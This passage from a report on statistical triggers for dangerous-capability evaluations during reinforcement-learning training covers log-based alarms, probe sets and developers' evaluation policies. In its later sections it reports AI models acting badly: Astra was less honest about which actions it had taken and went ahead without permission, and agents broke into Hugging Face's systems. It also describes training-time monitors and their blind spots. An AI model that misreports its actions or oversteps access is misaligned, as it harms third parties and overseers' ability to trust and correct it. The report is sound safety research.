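The test is very sensitive to errors in the forecast. If the forecast is 2 points too low throughout, the average time to a false alarm drops from 930 readings to 38, and Khatri and colleagues put the margin of error on their fitted ceilings at 2 points. Raising $k$ from 0.5 to 1 brings the average back to 930 readings even with that error. However, it slows detection when the forecast is right, so that detecting an 8-point jump takes about 6 readings and a 4-point jump about 38. The developer should also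 restart the sum and refit the forecast after any change to the reward, the token limit or the training method.

For problem families that the model almost never solves, there is no rising curve to forecast, so the software can count full successes instead. If a family has averaged four successes per 50 steps, chance alone would produce 11 or more in about 0.3% of 50-step stretches. If the success rate rose tenfold, 11 or more would be almost certain.

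Policy entropy and response length are better used to decide what to check after a training-reward alarm than as alarms themselves, unless a developer's own past runs show that the extra alarms help. Three independent alarms with a 5% false-alarm rate each would have a combined rate of 14% if any one of them could trigger an evaluation.

The developer should set all the limits by replaying a few past runs that used the same training method as the new run and had held-out evaluations frequent enough to show when the jumps occurred. In *Predictable GRPO*, Ghosh and colleagues predict that the variance of the reward's random fluctuations is inversely proportional to the group size, the number of rollouts per prompt. If so, a limit on raw reward that suits groups of 16 would be too tight for groups of four, where the fluctuations would be twice as large.

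The false alarm rate is easy to estimate this way because most stretches of most runs contain no jump. The detection rate is much harder to estimate because there are few jumps to test the rule on. If past runs contain five jumps and the rule catches all five, the true detection rate could still be as low as 55% at 95% confidence. Showing that it is at least 90% takes 29 jumps without a miss, and few developers will have that many from one training method.

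A small probe set, a fixed collection of problems that the run never trains on, can cover what the training batches leave out. The problems should span several fields and have answers that a program can check. In a run with 1,024 rollouts per step, attempting each of 200 probe problems once every 50 steps adds 0.4% to the number of responses. However, a set this small can miss small gains. If 20 of the 200 problems concern one field and the model's success rate there rises from zero to 1%, the chance of at least one success at a given check is 18%. Making ten attempts at each of those 20 problems raises it to 87%.

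Finally, the developer needs to run full evaluations on a fixed schedule, whatever the logs look like. These limit how long a missed jump in capability can go unnoticed. They also provide data for checking the trigger, because a developer who evaluates only after alarms can't find out how many jumps the trigger missed.

### How often an alarm would be right

Suppose a run of 10,000 steps has 200 intervals of 50 steps, and a capability jump happens in one of them. Suppose also that the trigger fires in 90% of intervals with a jump and in 5% of those without. The expected number of alarms is

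$$0.9 + 199 \times 0.05 = 10.85$$

The developer would therefore run about 11 full evaluations instead of 200. Only about 8% of those would find a jump, and the trigger would miss one jump in ten. These figures rest on assumed detection and false-alarm rates. Verma gives neither rate for his limits, and Sun and colleagues, who documented the DELTA jumps, did not test an alarm on them.

Tightening the limit makes each alarm more credible but misses more jumps. If the trigger's readings follow a normal distribution with the same spread in both kinds of interval, 90% detection at a 5% false-alarm rate also fixes the other possibilities:

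| False-alarm rate | Jumps missed | Evaluations per run | Evaluations that find a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 41 | 2% |
| 5% | 10% | 11 | 8% |
| 1% | 27% | 2.7 | 27% |
| 0.1% | 56% | 0.6 | 69% |

An 8% success rate compares well with evaluating at every interval, but less well with running 11 evaluations at regular intervals. A capability jump usually lasts, so the regular schedule would also find it, on average about nine intervals late. The benefit of the trigger is therefore mostly finding the jump those nine intervals sooner. That is 450 steps, or about 32 hours at the speed of the DELTA run. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the developer would do with the time. Earlier detection matters most for a model that might acquire a dangerous ability while it has access to tools.

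Combining the trigger with a schedule removes most of the trigger's risk. Evaluating every 20 intervals adds ten evaluations to the run, for a total of about 20, and any lasting jump that the evaluation can measure is then noticed within 1,000 steps.

A developer can run fewer full evaluations by first running a larger probe set after each alarm. Suppose this quick test uses a twentieth of the compute of a full evaluation and confirms 90% of real jumps and 10% of false alarms. The developer then runs about 1.8 full evaluations, 45% of which find a jump. Total compute falls from the equivalent of 10.85 full evaluations to about 2.3. But the share of jumps that both the log and the quick test catch falls to 81%, or lower if the quick test tends to miss the same jumps as the log.

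Jumps are also more likely after an increase in the token limit, a new set of problems or a switch from partial credit to an all-or-nothing reward. If one in five such changes brings a jump, and the detection and false-alarm rates are the same as before, an alarm soon after a change is right about 82% of the time. A one-in-five chance of a jump is high enough to justify scheduling an evaluation after every planned change, without waiting for an alarm.

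### Abilities that the training prompts never exercise

All of these calculations assume that the jump in capability affects the logged metrics. If a model trains only on mathematics, its training logs don't measure how well it writes exploits for software flaws, so neither more frequent logging nor better statistics can reveal a jump in that skill.

Abilities outside the training prompts change during such runs. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, a model trained only on logic puzzles more than doubled its accuracy on AIME competition mathematics problems, which the puzzle reward does not measure. In Cheng and colleagues' mathematics-only run, the score for answering questions in conversation rose steeply while a tool-use score fell. A rising mathematics reward can therefore accompany either gains or losses in other abilities.

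The detection rate for an ability of this kind depends on how closely it moves with the skills in the training prompts. Suppose that a trigger detects 90% of jumps in mathematics, that half of the jumps in hacking ability come with one in mathematics, and that the other half are unrelated. The trigger then catches about 45% of all hacking jumps through the link to mathematics, plus 5% of the unrelated half by chance, for a total of about 48%. A developer would have to measure how often the jumps coincide by testing checkpoints from past runs in both fields.

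The direct remedy is to add probes from the missing field. Probes for a dangerous ability can be short exercises in an isolated environment, such as finding a known flaw in a small program, scored by pass@k.

A supplement that needs less compute would be to measure KL divergence on a fixed collection of stored texts from other fields. This compares the current model's next-token probabilities on each text with the starting model's, without generating or scoring any responses. A large change would show that training on mathematics had altered how the model handles, say, security code, but not whether the model had become better or worse at it. Such a change would be a reason to run the hazard tests early, though the method needs checking on past runs before anyone relies on it.

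Some properties that matter for safety are not abilities. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal testing, and thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the company's head of safety systems on the reasons, as reported in the *Wall Street Journal*. Compared with its predecessor, the model was less honest about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. A reward for completing tasks could stay level or rise while either behavior got worse.

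### What developers' rules set off an evaluation

Companies' published rules mainly use stages of development, amounts of compute and alerts about behaviour to decide when to evaluate a model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that most call for some evaluation during training. The rules differ in how they set the timing.

An early approach was to schedule evaluations by training compute. The 2023 draft of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, called for dangerous-capability tests at least every time effective training compute doubled. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* supports short intervals on the ground that in-context learning (learning a task from examples in the prompt) emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. A capability that matters for risk might therefore appear within a threefold increase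 or less.

Compute is a poor guide to when to run a full evaluation during reinforcement learning. *Predictable GRPO* puts the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute. A rule based on doublings of raw compute would not have triggered an evaluation during that training, even though the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose about fivefold. A rule based on "effective" compute, which also counts gains from better methods, could trigger one sooner, but it would require an estimate of how much the reinforcement learning had helped. The problem may be smaller for newer models, since the same paper cites a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute between OpenAI's o1 and o3.

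Under the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers define and justify their own trigger points for lighter evaluations over a model's life, in terms such as time, training compute or stage of development. A rule based on training logs could serve as one of these points if the developer could justify it. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026) explains the company's approach to the Code and to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. It applies OpenAI's risk-assessment processes to models that the company has deployed externally, and in some cases internally where the risk is that a model circumvents oversight. On that wording, an undeployed checkpoint falls outside these processes. The company says that its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go further than the law.

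After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI began in August to require monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as its Sol model. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every sampled token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more compute. When the system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false positive. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

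This kind of alarm is based on what the model does with its tools, so it can detect behavior that reward, entropy and length don't measure, such as an attempted break-in during a mathematics run. But it can't detect an ability that the model has and doesn't use. The requirement also depends on the model's capability level, so the developer has to know when a model in training reaches that level. OpenAI extended the monitoring to all use of Astra with tools only after its August finding about the model's cyber capabilities. It also held back its largest planned run while it trained and evaluated at a smaller scale, so in that case it needed the evidence before the run.

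OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. A safety case is an evidence-based argument about risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI describes safety cases as a goal it is working towards.

Several of OpenAI's guidelines set conditions for stopping a run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested and set thresholds that block a run. They should also use checkpoints from frontier runs to attack their own test environments and close the gaps. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that each of several senior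 managers should be able to veto a run, and that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. thezvi's list of headings includes analysis of prior runs and backtesting, which a developer would also need to set the limits of a log-based trigger.

Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and again before external deployment. OpenAI also evaluates during training how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits.

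Stage reviews are a good fallback because they happen on schedule, whatever the training curves look like. But in a run that lasts for weeks, they are too far apart to show when a jump in capability occurred. A log-based trigger could prompt an evaluation between reviews, but reviews should never be postponed because the logs show no change.

Outside organisations have also begun to test models in training. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, in the newsletter thezvi, describes agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors receive the checkpoints, training data and evaluation results that each assessment needs, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will concentrate on monitoring training runs. Assessors like these could compare checkpoints from before and after an alarm to test whether the model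 had changed in fields that its training prompts never covered.
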